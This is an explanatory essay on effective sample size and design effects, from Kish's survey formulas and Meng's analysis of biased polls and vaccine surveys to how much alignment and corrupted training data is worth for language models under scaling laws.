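# Effective sample size for training data, and how much alignment data is enough

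## Effective sample size and the kinds of training data

Developers train large language models on two kinds of data, in very unequal amounts. The larger is general text, mostly from the web, which they count in trillions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The smaller is alignment data, which consists of examples that people or other models have written, chosen or checked to shape how the model behaves. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every training stage of an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute trained the model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text. Later training included about 86,000 safety examples in one stage and about 12,000 in another.

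To judge whether 86,000 is plenty or far too few, a developer needs a common unit for both stocks of data. Survey statisticians have had such a unit, the effective sample size, since the 1960s. It is the number of randomly chosen respondents that would give the same accuracy as a flawed sample.

### The design effect

The standard of comparison is the simple random sample, in which every set of n people has the same chance of selection. Suppose we ask the n people in such a sample their income. Their average will differ from the population average by an amount that changes from one sample to the next. The variance of the sample average measures how much it varies across repeated samples. It equals σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of income across the population, so doubling n halves this variance.

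Few national surveys work like this, because it costs too much to send interviewers to 2,000 scattered homes. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, credit the statistician Leslie Kish with the term "design effect" for the price of departing from the standard:

design effect = variance under the actual design / variance under simple random sampling of the same size

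effective sample size = n / design effect

Kish left two working formulas. The first deals with clusters. Interviewers usually visit a limited number of villages and knock on several doors in each, and neighbours resemble each other. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much. At 0, two households in one village are no more alike than any two in the country; at 1, everyone in a village gives the same answer. With m households per village,

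design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

an expression that Lynn and Gabler trace to Kish's work of 1965. With 20 households per village and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, and 2,000 interviews in 100 villages are worth 1,026 random ones. A correlation that looks negligible has cost half the sample. More interviews in the same villages help less and less. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of villages divided by ρ, here 100/0.05 = 2,000, however many doors the interviewers knock on. According to Kalton and colleagues, ρ is near zero for age and sex and around 0.03 to 0.05 for some other variables, but it can be high for a question such as whether people have access to a clinic in their village.

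The second formula deals with unequal weights. Take a country of two regions, one with 80 per cent of the households and one with 20, and a survey that interviews 1,000 households in each. For a national average the statistician has to count each household in the large region four times as heavily as one in the small region. If w is the weight of a household,

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

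The weights add up to 5,000 and their squares to 17,000, so the effective sample size is 25,000,000/17,000, or 1,471 households out of 2,000, and the design effect is 1.36. With equal weights, the formula gives n. It assumes that the weights are unrelated to the answers and that answers vary equally in both regions, and it can be badly misleading when these assumptions fail. In one example from Kalton and colleagues, 5 per cent of the large region and 50 per cent of the small one have the trait in question. The same sample then has a design effect of 0.67, which means its estimate is more precise than one from a simple random sample of the same size.

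For surveys with both clustering and unequal weights, Kish intuitively multiplied the two design effects. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, later derived this formula from an explicit model and showed that, when clusters are equal in size, the true design effect is no larger than the product. Clusters and weights like those above would give a design effect of 1.36 × 1.95 = 2.65, so 2,000 interviews would have an effective sample size of about 754.

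Each estimate from a survey has its own design effect. For the national average, the two-region sample has an effective size of 1,471 households. For the small region's average, it supplies 1,000 households where a proportional sample would have supplied 400, so it is the better sample for anyone who cares mainly about that region. Alignment data is somewhat similar. Developers deliberately oversample a small part of all possible text, and the value of doing so depends on whether one measures average performance or behavior in the rare conversations where safety is at stake.

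### Random and systematic error

Kish's formulas concern random error, which varies from sample to sample and shrinks as the sample grows. Systematic error, or bias, pushes the result in the same direction every time. In a poll on a question that splits the public evenly, the typical random error is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 random respondents and 0.16 with 100,000. If people on one side are more willing to answer, and this shifts the result by two points, the shift is still two points with 100,000 respondents. Mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias, combines both kinds of error. Using it in place of the variance in the numerator of the design effect extends the design effect to data that were not drawn at random.

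Training data can contain either kind of error. Annotators' careless slips in different directions partly cancel out over many labels. But if the annotators all favour longer answers, training a model on ten times as many of their labels will only teach it that preference more firmly.

### How developers make a language model

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, its parameters, to turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the developer adjusts the parameters so that the tokens that actually come next in a corpus receive higher probability. Loss is the model's average prediction error on text it has not seen. Pretraining uses nearly all the data. The corpus in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on an NVIDIA model, holds 25 trillion tokens, while *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues,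 2026) describes a smaller open model pretrained on 7.1 trillion.

Midtraining continues next-token prediction on better or more specific text. Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE were each midtrained on about 100 billion tokens, with an emphasis on subjects such as mathematics and reasoning. Papers differ on whether midtraining is part of pretraining. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) treats it as the cooldown at the end of pretraining, while *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a separate stage.

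At this point the model continues a text well but does not reliably do what a user asks. Fine-tuning trains it further on prompts paired with desired answers. Developers usually compute the loss on the answer alone, so that the model learns to write answers rather than prompts. How many examples this takes is far from settled. In *Lecture 2* of a course on these later stages of training, Lambert says that 1,000 to 10,000 good examples can be enough within one domain, and that about a million prompts are enough for an excellent general model.

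Preference data records which of two answers to the same prompt a person or another model judged better. Many developers use such pairs to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The usual assumption is that the judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

and training moves the scores until the recorded verdicts become as likely as possible. Only the difference between scores matters. Direct preference optimization, the method in both Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves. In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for good ones, either from a model that judges them or from an automatic check.

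Ettinger and colleagues give the following amounts for the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before it answers. The table leaves out a short training stage that increases how much text the model can take in at once.

| Stage | One unit of data | Amount in Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | a token | up to 5.9 trillion |
| Midtraining | a token | 100 billion |
| Fine-tuning | a prompt with a wanted answer | about 2.25 million |
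| Preference data | a prompt with a better and a worse answer | 200,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | a prompt | about 100,000 |

Safety examples mostly enter after midtraining. In Olmo 3 they make up about 4 per cent of the fine-tuning examples and 6 per cent of the preference pairs, but a tiny fraction of the total training tokens. Lambert puts the whole fine-tuning set at about 20 billion tokens, or nearly 9,000 per example. If the 86,000 safety examples were of average length, they would total some 0.8 billion tokens, or one for every 7,700 tokens of pretraining text. The true total is probably lower, since the long answers are likely to be the mathematical ones.

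Some researchers now add safety text earlier in training because, as Zhao and colleagues argue, safe behaviour learned in one stage can fade when later training contains no safety data. They built a midtraining corpus from 185,000 prompts, with about 200 million tokens of safety and general reasoning data combined. On an 8-billion-parameter model, it cut the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that succeed, from 25.4 to 4.9 per cent. The baseline was a model without any fine-tuning, which makes the gain look larger, but Zhao and colleagues also report lower rates than rival recipes after all the models had been fine-tuned. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* isolates the effect of timing by training one model on alignment text from the first token of pretraining and another on the same text only in midtraining.

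### The basic scaling law

For pretraining there is a standard formula that connects the amount of data with the result. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses with

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens; the other letters are constants that the researcher estimates from the training runs. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the preceding text rarely determines the next word. A/N^α is the loss added when the model is too small to represent all the patterns in the text, and B/D^β is the loss added when there is too little text to learn them from. Researchers call the formula the Chinchilla law, after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to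 test it.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data from a published graph and found that the original constants were inaccurate, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the model-size term is 0.081 and the data term is 0.075, which gives a loss of about 1.97. Doubling the number of training tokens would lower the data term to 0.058.

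Doubling the number of respondents halves the variance of a survey estimate, but halving the data term takes 6.7 times the tokens, or about 11 times with Hoffmann and colleagues' original exponent of 0.2849. Small differences in loss therefore correspond to large differences in data. At Chinchilla's size, a 0.01 increase in loss is equivalent to removing 29 per cent of the tokens, and Besiroglu and colleagues could read the graph only to within about 0.01.

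*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that, because the two exponents are close to each other, the best ratio of tokens to parameters for a given amount of computing power hardly changes with scale. Besiroglu and colleagues put this ratio at around 20. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the law describes the original runs well, but that its predictions worsen as the gap in computing power widens between the runs used to fit it and the run being predicted. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that the law also assumes every token is new to the model. However, developers who run short of good text repeat it.

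One can include effective sample size in the formula by replacing D with the equivalent number of reference-quality tokens, as *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) does for corrupted text. Alignment data is harder to include because D counts all tokens alike and L is an average over general text. A few thousand refusals barely change L, however much they change the model's behaviour, so a developer can't use the law alone to decide how many to collect.

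### Four questions for any conversion

An exchange rate is the number of units of one data source that give the same result as one unit of another, for a particular model and measure. To specify the rate, we need to answer four questions, and we can answer all of them for the two-region survey.

1. What is the reference unit? There it is a household drawn at random from the whole country. For training data it might be a clean token, or a label from an expert.
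2. Which error does the conversion measure? The survey's figure refers to the variance of the national average. A developer might choose the loss on general text, or the rate of harmful answers, and get a different figure.
3. What exchange rate results? It takes 1.36 of the survey's interviews to match one random interview.
4. Where does the conversion break down? The 1.36 no longer holds when the question turns to the small region alone, or when answers vary much more in one region than in the other. It also takes no account of households that refuse to answer because of what they would have said.

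## Two large surveys that were worth few random respondents

People who refuse to answer because of what they would have said can spoil a survey of any size, and Kish's formulas do not account for this. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) gives an exact formula for the resulting error. One of the questions behind the formula came from the statistician Thomas Louis, who asked whether to put more trust in a survey that samples 1 per cent of the population and gets answers from 60 per cent of those people, or in self-reported records that cover 80 per cent of the population but not at random.

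### The error of a sample average

Suppose we want the average of Y over a population of N people, where Y might be 1 for each vaccinated person and 0 for everyone else. Our data contain n of these people, a share f = n/N of the population. Let R be 1 for each person in the data and 0 for everyone else. Every average in the derivation is over the whole population.

1. The average in our data is the sum of Y over the people in it, divided by n. Dividing top and bottom by N turns this into average(R × Y) / f.
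2. Subtracting the true average of Y leaves the error, (average(R × Y) − f × average(Y)) / f. Since f is the average of R, the top line is the covariance of R and Y, which measures how far the two rise and fall together.
3. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations. R takes only the values 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Let σ be the standard deviation of Y and ρ the correlation.

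This gives

error = ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ / f = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It is positive when people with high values of Y are more likely to end up in the data, and negative when they are less likely to. For example, suppose a village has ten people, five of them vaccinated, and a survey reaches three vaccinated people and one unvaccinated person. The survey gives a vaccination rate of 0.75 when the true rate is 0.5. Here ρ is 0.408, √(0.6/0.4) is 1.225 and σ is 0.5, and their product is the error of 0.25. The formula holds however the data were collected, because it only rewrites the error, but the values in the data must be accurate.

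To get a design effect, we square the error and average it over repetitions of the same way of collecting data. The mean squared error is E[ρ²] × (1 − f)/f × σ², where E[ρ²] is the average of ρ². A simple random sample of the same size has variance (1 − f)/n × σ² × N/(N − 1), which is practically σ²/n when the population is much larger than the sample. Dividing the first by the second,

design effect = (N − 1) × E[ρ²]

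and looking for the simple random sample with the same mean squared error,

effective sample size ≈ f/(1 − f) × 1/E[ρ²]

In a simple random sample, ρ differs from zero only by chance and its square averages 1/(N − 1), so the design effect is 1. For the roughly 137 million people who voted in the US in 2016, ρ would typically be about 0.00008 in magnitude. Researchers who take answers from whoever is willing to respond can't expect a correlation that small.

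The design effect now depends on the population size instead of the sample size. For a given nonzero average ρ, the error relative to that of a random sample grows with √N, which Meng calls the law of large populations. With a ρ of 0.05, which most researchers would consider negligible, data on half of all eligible US voters, or 115 million people, have an effective sample size of at most 400.

In Louis's question, the survey ends up with 0.6 per cent of the population and the records with 80 per cent. The factor √((1 − f)/f) is 12.9 for the survey and 0.5 for the records, so the records are more accurate as long as their ρ is less than about 26 times the survey's. If they covered only half the population, the limit would be 13 times. Meng supposes that refusals raise the survey's ρ to 0.00026, five times its chance level among US voters. The records would then be more accurate with a ρ of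 up to 0.0068 at 80 per cent coverage, or up to 0.0034 at 50 per cent.

### The polls of 2016

We can judge whether 0.0034 is a large value of ρ by comparing it with values from real data. Election surveys are useful for this because the true average is known after the vote. Meng used a large online survey, the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, and compared the answers of 35,829 confirmed voters with the 2016 result in each state and in Washington, D.C. The values of ρ for Hillary Clinton's support centred on zero. Nearly all the values for Donald Trump's support were negative, and they centred near −0.005.

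Meng also used the states to test the law of large populations. If Trump's supporters were equally reluctant in every state, the error, measured in units of random sampling error, should grow with the square root of a state's electorate, which is a slope of 0.5 on logarithmic scales. Meng found a slope of 0.44, with a standard error of 0.09. For Clinton, the slope was 0.15, with a standard error of 0.16; it would be 0 if there were no selection.

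Meng then applied the −0.005 to all the polls from the last weeks before the election. By a rough guess, these polls reached up to 1 per cent of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people. Suppose voters are evenly split, and 0.95 per cent of Trump's supporters answer a poll, compared with 1.05 per cent of everyone else. The combined polls then put Trump at 47.5 per cent. Here ρ is −0.005, ρ² is 1/39,600 and f/(1 − f) is 1/99, so the effective sample size is 39,600/99 = 400. The usual 95 per cent margin of error for 400 random respondents is 5 percentage points. A pollster who treated the 2.3 million as a random sample would report a margin of less than 0.07 points.

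The figure of 400 is an illustration rather than a measurement. It carries ρ over from a survey of about 0.03 per cent of the voters to polls of 1 per cent, and ρ need not stay the same on the way. Suppose instead that the gap between the two groups' response rates is always a tenth of the average rate. Then ρ grows roughly with √f, the bias is 2.5 points at any sample size, and

effective sample size = 1 / (1/n + 1/400)

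which comes to 286 for 1,000 responses, 385 for 10,000 and 400 for 2.3 million. The survey of 100 villages had a ceiling of the same kind, at 2,000 households. There, however, the statistician could raise the ceiling by adding villages, and could estimate ρ's counterpart, the intraclass correlation, from the answers themselves.

### Three surveys of vaccination

In early 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted first doses of the COVID-19 vaccines, while several surveys asked people whether they had had one. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys of US adults with the CDC count. By mid-May all three estimates were too high. The last column of the table allows for a 5 per cent error in the CDC count.

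| Survey | How it found respondents | Responses | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | invitations to active Facebook users | about 250,000 a week | 17 points | 14 to 20 |
| Census Household Pulse | texts and emails to households on the census address list | about 75,000 a wave | 14 points | 11 to 17 |
| Axios-Ipsos | a standing panel, recruited by post | about 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points | 1 to 7 |

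The smallest survey's 95 per cent interval contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the intervals of the two large surveys almost never did. Bradley and colleagues calculated that the Delphi-Facebook survey's effective sample size in April was below 10. A rough check gives a similar figure. When about half of all adults are vaccinated, a random sample of nine people has a typical error of 0.5/√9, or 17 points. By the same arithmetic, errors of 14 and 4.2 points correspond to about 13 and 140 random respondents.

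Here the reference unit is an adult drawn at random from the whole country, and the error is the mean squared error of the estimated national vaccination rate. The exchange rate is at least 25,000 Facebook responses to one random respondent.

Weighting did little to prevent this. According to *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias in Estimates* (2023), the Delphi-Facebook weights used only age and gender to correct for refusals among Facebook users. Bradley and colleagues found that people without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, were still underrepresented by nearly 20 points after weighting. But the Household Pulse also weighted by education and race, and its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave of the Axios-Ipsos survey by age and gender alone, its estimate was 2 points too high,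 compared with 11 for Delphi-Facebook in the same period. This suggests that recruitment was the larger problem. Ipsos draws its panel from a list of postal addresses and gives a tablet and internet access to people who have neither. The Household Pulse could reach only households for which the Census Bureau had a phone number or an email address, about 81 per cent of those listed.

Smaller surveys can be inaccurate too. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the official count.

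### Does a larger sample make bias worse?

Bradley and colleagues wrote that small biases are "compounded as sample size increases". Meng had named this the big data paradox, meaning that the more data we have, the more surely we fool ourselves. The statistician Andrew Gelman agreed that quality matters more than quantity but saw no paradox. He pointed out that the two large surveys would have been just as biased if they had been smaller, so bias persists as a sample grows and does not compound. Shiro Kuriwaki, a coauthor, replied that "persist" was exactly right, and that by "compounded" they had meant that bias makes up a larger share of the total error as the sample grows. Meng added that the paradox lies in people's expectations, because they keep calculating margins of error that leave out the bias.

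Gelman's wording is the better guide for anyone buying data. In the polling example with a constant gap in response rates, bias makes up about 71 per cent of the mean squared error with 1,000 responses and nearly all of it with 2.3 million. The additional responses don't make the estimate worse, but they are worth almost nothing, and they shrink the margin of error around a wrong number.

### One survey, several effective sample sizes

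Alex Reinhart and Ryan Tibshirani, who helped run the Delphi-Facebook survey, objected to this kind of analysis. They had designed the survey to detect outbreaks early and to compare places, and a constant bias does little damage to either use. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) responded to an early draft that put the survey's effective sample size at 20, which is too few people to rank 50 states at all. They estimated that ranking the states by vaccination rate as accurately as the survey did would take nearly 4,000 random respondents on 27 March, close to the survey's worst date. The figure was over 70,000 earlier in the campaign and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer.

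This is hard to argue with, because the same responses were worth fewer than 10 random respondents for one purpose and thousands for another, just as the two-region survey had different design effects for the country and for the small region. Bradley and colleagues partly answered it by pointing out that the survey also exaggerated the speed of the vaccination campaign and ranked the states poorly in March. But they, too, found that the ranking agreed much better with the CDC's by May.

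Reinhart and Tibshirani also showed that ρ can rise while people's willingness to answer stays the same. In their example, half the population is twice as likely to be vaccinated as the other half and four times as likely to respond. The survey overstates the national rate by 3 points when 20 per cent of the more vaccinated half have had the vaccine, and by 12 points when 80 per cent have. So a higher ρ at a later date doesn't prove that a survey has got worse. Bradley and colleagues give the same caveat.

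Reinhart and Tibshirani's last objection concerns false answers. The two large surveys asked people directly whether they had had a vaccine. Axios-Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, with "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of the options. Some unvaccinated people may have found the Axios-Ipsos question easier to answer honestly. Reinhart and Tibshirani offer this as one possibility among many, and no one had put both versions to the same group of people. Bradley and colleagues accept that ρ is no longer a plain correlation when some answers are false, but maintain that the effective sample size remains valid because they calculate it from the total error. That seems right, but it means a researcher can't tell from a low figure whether to look for different respondents or write a better question.

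Meng had stated several of these limits in 2018. Data quality is specific to a study because it depends on the quantity being estimated and the method of analysis. The formula applies to averages, and finding a counterpart for other quantities, such as the largest value in a population, was an open problem. The most serious practical limit is that researchers can't calculate ρ from the sample alone. Everyone in the sample has R = 1, so it contains no direct information about how they differ from the people outside it. Meng could calculate ρ only after the election, and Bradley and colleagues could do so only because the CDC was counting doses. Without such a benchmark, researchers can at best borrow a plausible value from a similar study.

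### From an average to a learned relation

A language model does not estimate one average. It learns how an output y depends on an input x, such as the next token given the text before it, or the answer given the question. Among the cases in the data with input x, the share with output y is

P(y | x, in the data) = P(y | x) × P(in the data | x, y) / P(in the data | x)

If the chance of entering the data depends only on x, the last two terms cancel, and the data show the true relation for every x that occurs in them. Statisticians then call the missing cases "missing at random". If the chance still depends on y once x is known, the cases are "missing not at random". *A Robust Classifier Under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias* (2023) sets out this distinction formally.

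Suppose patients report on a website whether a treatment worked. Young patients post ten times as often as old ones, and the treatment works better for the young. The site's overall success rate is then too high, and ρ may be large. Yet a model that predicts success from age learns the right rate for both groups, though less precisely for the old. Now suppose instead that the treatment works for half of the patients at every age, and that those it helped are three times as likely to post. At every age, 75 per cent of the posts then report success. As more posts are added, a model trained on them will get closer to predicting 75 per cent, although the true rate is 50 per cent.

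Selection on outputs can also happen through a factor missing from the data. A bank learns whether a loan is repaid only if an employee approved it, and the employee may have relied on an unrecorded impression of the applicant. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) notes that in such cases the error on the data may not reflect the true error, even with an infinitely large sample.

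Selection on inputs, by contrast, has a price that behaves like Kish's design effect. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, studied a model trained on inputs from one distribution, the source, and used on inputs from another, the target. They proved that with ordinary training, in which every example counts equally, the avoidable loss on the target shrinks in proportion to

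Tr(I_T × I_S⁻¹) / n

and that no other method can do better by more than a constant factor. I_S and I_T are Fisher information matrices. They measure how much an average example from the source and from the target reveals about each of the model's parameters, and Tr adds up the entries on the diagonal. When source and target are the same, the trace is simply the number of parameters.

Suppose, for example, that a model has one parameter for each of two subjects. The first subject makes up 90 per cent of the training examples and the second 10 per cent, but users ask about both equally often. The trace is 0.5/0.9 + 0.5/0.1 = 5.6, compared with 2 for matched data. The design effect is therefore 2.8, so 10,000 examples are worth about 3,600 matched ones, and 100,000 are worth about 36,000. This ratio stays the same as the dataset grows, so the effective sample size has no ceiling like the limit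 of 400 in the polls.

The result depends on conditions that a developer cannot assume. One is that the source data must cover the target, because the trace grows without limit as the second subject's share of the source goes to zero. *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2024) describes a common case where coverage fails. Clinical studies have strict rules about which patients may take part, so a model trained on their data has no information about the patients left out.

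The model must also be able to represent the true relation. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) explains that a model too simple to do this will fit well only in some regions of the input, so it helps to give more weight to the training examples that resemble the target. Ge and colleagues argue, plausibly, that very large models come close to being able to represent the true relation, but their proof also assumes a loss with a single minimum, which neural networks generally do not have. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) found no systematic studies of models that have more parameters than examples but still cannot represent the true relation.

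Text adds a further difficulty because, in pretraining, each token is first an output to predict and then part of the input for all later tokens. A filter that reads a whole document before deciding whether to keep it therefore selects on outputs. If it removes every page that contains an insult, the model learns that insults are rarer than they are, whatever words precede them. Whether this adds or removes bias depends on the target the developer chooses. The developer may want a model that treats insults as rarer, in which case the filtered text is closer to the target than the raw text was.

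The people who write training data also select what goes into it, before any developer does. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) examined what people leave out when they caption pictures. Hardly anyone writes that a cat is to the left of a dog, or that a photograph contains no parrots. In LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web, they estimated that 0.1 per cent of captions express a spatial relation visible in the picture, 0.1 per cent a negation, 0.2 per cent an order in time and 1.7 per cent a count. They then tested 32 OpenCLIP models, which match images with captions, trained on between 80 million and 2 billion images. More data and larger models did not improve performance on spatial relations or order in time, and improved it very little on negation. Counting improved, but so slowly that reaching human accuracy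 would take several orders of magnitude more computing power.

Changing the annotators' instructions helped where increasing scale had not. For the same 100 pictures, annotators who followed an older dataset's instructions used negation in 2 captions and described order in time in 2. When Kamath and colleagues explicitly asked for both, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. They had no budget to train a model from scratch on such captions, but in a small test they fine-tuned another model on 26,000 examples, 39 per cent of which involved counting. Its counting accuracy rose from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent, compared with 50.7 per cent after fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary examples.

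The OpenCLIP models are old, and the failure is not permanent. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, scored 97.6 per cent on the spatial test and 64.7 per cent on negation, though OpenAI has not published its training data. For ordinary captions, however, the experiment resembles the vaccine surveys. The omissions came from how people write captions, so another billion captions written the same way contained the same omissions.

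### What population does text come from?

Meng's formula requires a population with a definite size and a true average. The census counts US adults, but it isn't clear what one would count for text. The population could be everything on the web today, everything anyone has written, or everything an English speaker might say. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens are a different share f of each, so their effective sample size would depend on which population is chosen.

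Linguists who compile collections of texts (corpora) have faced this problem for decades. In a mailing-list discussion, Adam Kilgarriff called it "wildly optimistic" to speak of a corpus that represents general English, because one would first have to know the population. Grieve-Smith (2014), in *Testing how representative a particular corpus is*, suggested putting the problem off and studying one genre at a time, within which texts vary less. Egbert, Biber and Gray (2022) list ten meanings that linguists have given to "representative" and find little consensus. Koplenig (2019), in *Against statistical significance*, concludes that corpora do not meet the assumptions needed to draw inferences about a language from a sample, and that corpus linguists should give up significance tests. *Representativeness in Corpus Design* advises defining the target population and the sampling method before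 deciding how many texts to collect.

A model developer's target is even harder to define because much of it does not exist yet. It consists of the requests people will make and the answers the developer wants them to get. No existing text is a random sample of these, least of all of the answers to harmful requests, where the wanted reply may differ from what most people online would write. A developer can instead choose a fixed set of test text or test prompts as the target and measure the loss or the rate of harmful answers on it. The calculation then no longer includes f and N, so the developer has to estimate an exchange rate by training models on different data and comparing their results. That rate holds only for that test set.

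## Text corrupted on purpose, and a scaling law with a quality term

An exchange rate is easiest to measure when the researcher has caused the damage. Anyone who scrambles a known share of a clean corpus knows exactly how much text there is and how much of it is bad, and can then train models on several versions and compare their losses. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman did this in *Scaling Laws Revisited*. They assume that a corpus of D tokens with quality Q is worth

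D_eff = D × g(Q)

clean tokens. Q is 1 for clean text and lower for worse text, and g is a function that equals 1 at Q = 1 and falls as quality falls. The reference unit is a clean token, and the error is the loss on held-out text. What remains is to find g.

### Two classical results

Statisticians have long known g for two simple kinds of damage. One is noise added to measurements. Suppose each of D measurements is the true value plus random noise with variance σ². Their average has variance σ²/D. If the noise in a reference measurement has variance 1, the average of D_eff reference measurements has variance 1/D_eff. The two are equal when

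D_eff = D / σ²

An instrument with twice the typical error of the reference has four times the variance, so 1,000 of its readings are worth 250.

The other is a yes-or-no label that someone accidentally flips with probability η < 1/2. The derivation takes three steps.

1. Let ℓ(y) be the model's loss on an example when the label is y. With flipped labels, the average loss is (1 − η) × ℓ(true label) + η × ℓ(wrong label), so training partly rewards the wrong answer.
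2. The researcher can cancel this by using a corrected loss, ((1 − η) × ℓ(recorded label) − η × ℓ(opposite label)) / (1 − 2η). Averaged over the flips, the terms with the wrong label cancel. The terms with the true label have the factor (1 − η)² − η², which is 1 − 2η, so the average is exactly ℓ(true label).
3. Dividing by 1 − 2η also magnifies the random fluctuations. It multiplies their variance by about 1/(1 − 2η)², and it takes that many times more labels to bring the variance back down.

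This gives

D_eff = D × (1 − 2η)²

With 10 per cent of labels flipped, 10,000 labels are worth 6,400 clean ones. With 25 per cent flipped they are worth 2,500, and with 40 per cent, 400. The formula is exact for estimating the share of positive labels when the true share is one half. If the true share is 90 per cent, 10,000 labels with 10 per cent flipped are worth about 3,900 clean ones instead of 6,400.

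The result also assumes that label flips are independent of the example, which is doubtful for preference labels, and that the researcher knows η and uses the corrected loss. Developers usually use the uncorrected loss. If 10 per cent of labels are flipped, a model trained with the uncorrected loss on examples that are always positive learns to give them a 90 per cent probability of being positive. Its loss on clean test labels cannot fall below −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, however many labels it is trained on.

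Subramanyam and colleagues set Q = 1 − η, which turns the factor into (2Q − 1)², but they are wrong that Q² approximates it well. The matching power of Q is the slope of the logarithm of (2Q − 1)² against the logarithm of Q. This slope is 4Q/(2Q − 1), which is 4 at Q = 1 and 6 at Q = 0.75. With a quarter of the labels flipped, using Q² would equate 10,000 labels to about 5,600 clean ones, more than twice the true 2,500.

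### The experiments

No such derivation exists for text, so Subramanyam and colleagues measured the effect on two tasks. They used 500,000, 1 million and 2 million sentence pairs for English-to-German translation, and 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens of web text for ordinary language modelling. They corrupted 0, 10, 20, 25, 30, 40 or 50 per cent of the samples and defined Q as the share left untouched. They blanked out half of the tokens in each corrupted translation pair, and replaced half of the tokens in each corrupted web text with random ones. They ran every combination of dataset size and corruption level three times, for a total of 63 training runs per task.

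They then fitted the Chinchilla law with one added factor:

L = A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ) + E

Each task used a single model size, so the fit could not separate A/N^α from E. The suggestion that better data allows a smaller model therefore rests on the formula, and no run tested it.

| Task | β | γ | γ/β | Value of a corpus with half its samples corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.250 | 0.173 | 0.69 | 62 per cent of clean |
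| Language modelling | 0.396 | 0.401 | 1.01 | 50 per cent of clean |

The last two columns are not in the paper, which compares γ itself with the classical exponents of 1 and 2. Because both values of γ are well below 1, Subramanyam and colleagues conclude that effective data shrinks more slowly than quality and that models are more robust than classical theory predicts. But γ is an exponent on the loss, and the classical exponents apply to the sample size. Two corpora give the same loss when

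D_eff^β = D^β × Q^γ, so D_eff = D × Q^(γ/β)

The paper's appendix contains this relation, with γ equal to β times the exponent on the data, but the main text does not use it. Someone who reads γ as the exponent on the data would value a half-corrupted web corpus at 76 per cent of a clean one, instead of the correct 50 per cent.

With an exponent of 1, D_eff is D × Q, the amount of text in untouched pages. Scrambling half the tokens in a web page therefore hurt the language model about as much as deleting the page. In translation, a corrupted pair kept roughly a quarter of its value, perhaps because a blank shows that something is missing, while a random word misleads the model. The loss rises slowly as corruption increases because it always responds slowly to the amount of data. Halving a clean corpus would raise the data term by the same 32 per cent as halving Q.

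The exchange rate also depends on the test and on how the model is trained. On text from outside the training distribution, γ/β was about 0.85, so the half-corrupted corpus was worth 55 per cent of a clean one. γ was 0.39 to 0.40 at two sensible learning rates (the learning rate sets how much each training step changes the parameters). It was 0.04 at a rate too low for the model to learn much, and 0.18 at a rate so high that training became unstable.

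### The rate falls at ten billion tokens

The law allows only one value for a half-corrupted corpus, whatever its size. The paper's table of individual runs lets us check this. For language modelling, the average losses were:

| Tokens | Clean | Half the samples corrupted | Penalty | Penalty implied by the fitted law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.403 | 4.701 | 0.298 | 0.310 |
| 1 billion | 3.824 | 3.953 | 0.129 | 0.125 |
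| 10 billion | 3.582 | 3.669 | 0.087 | 0.050 |

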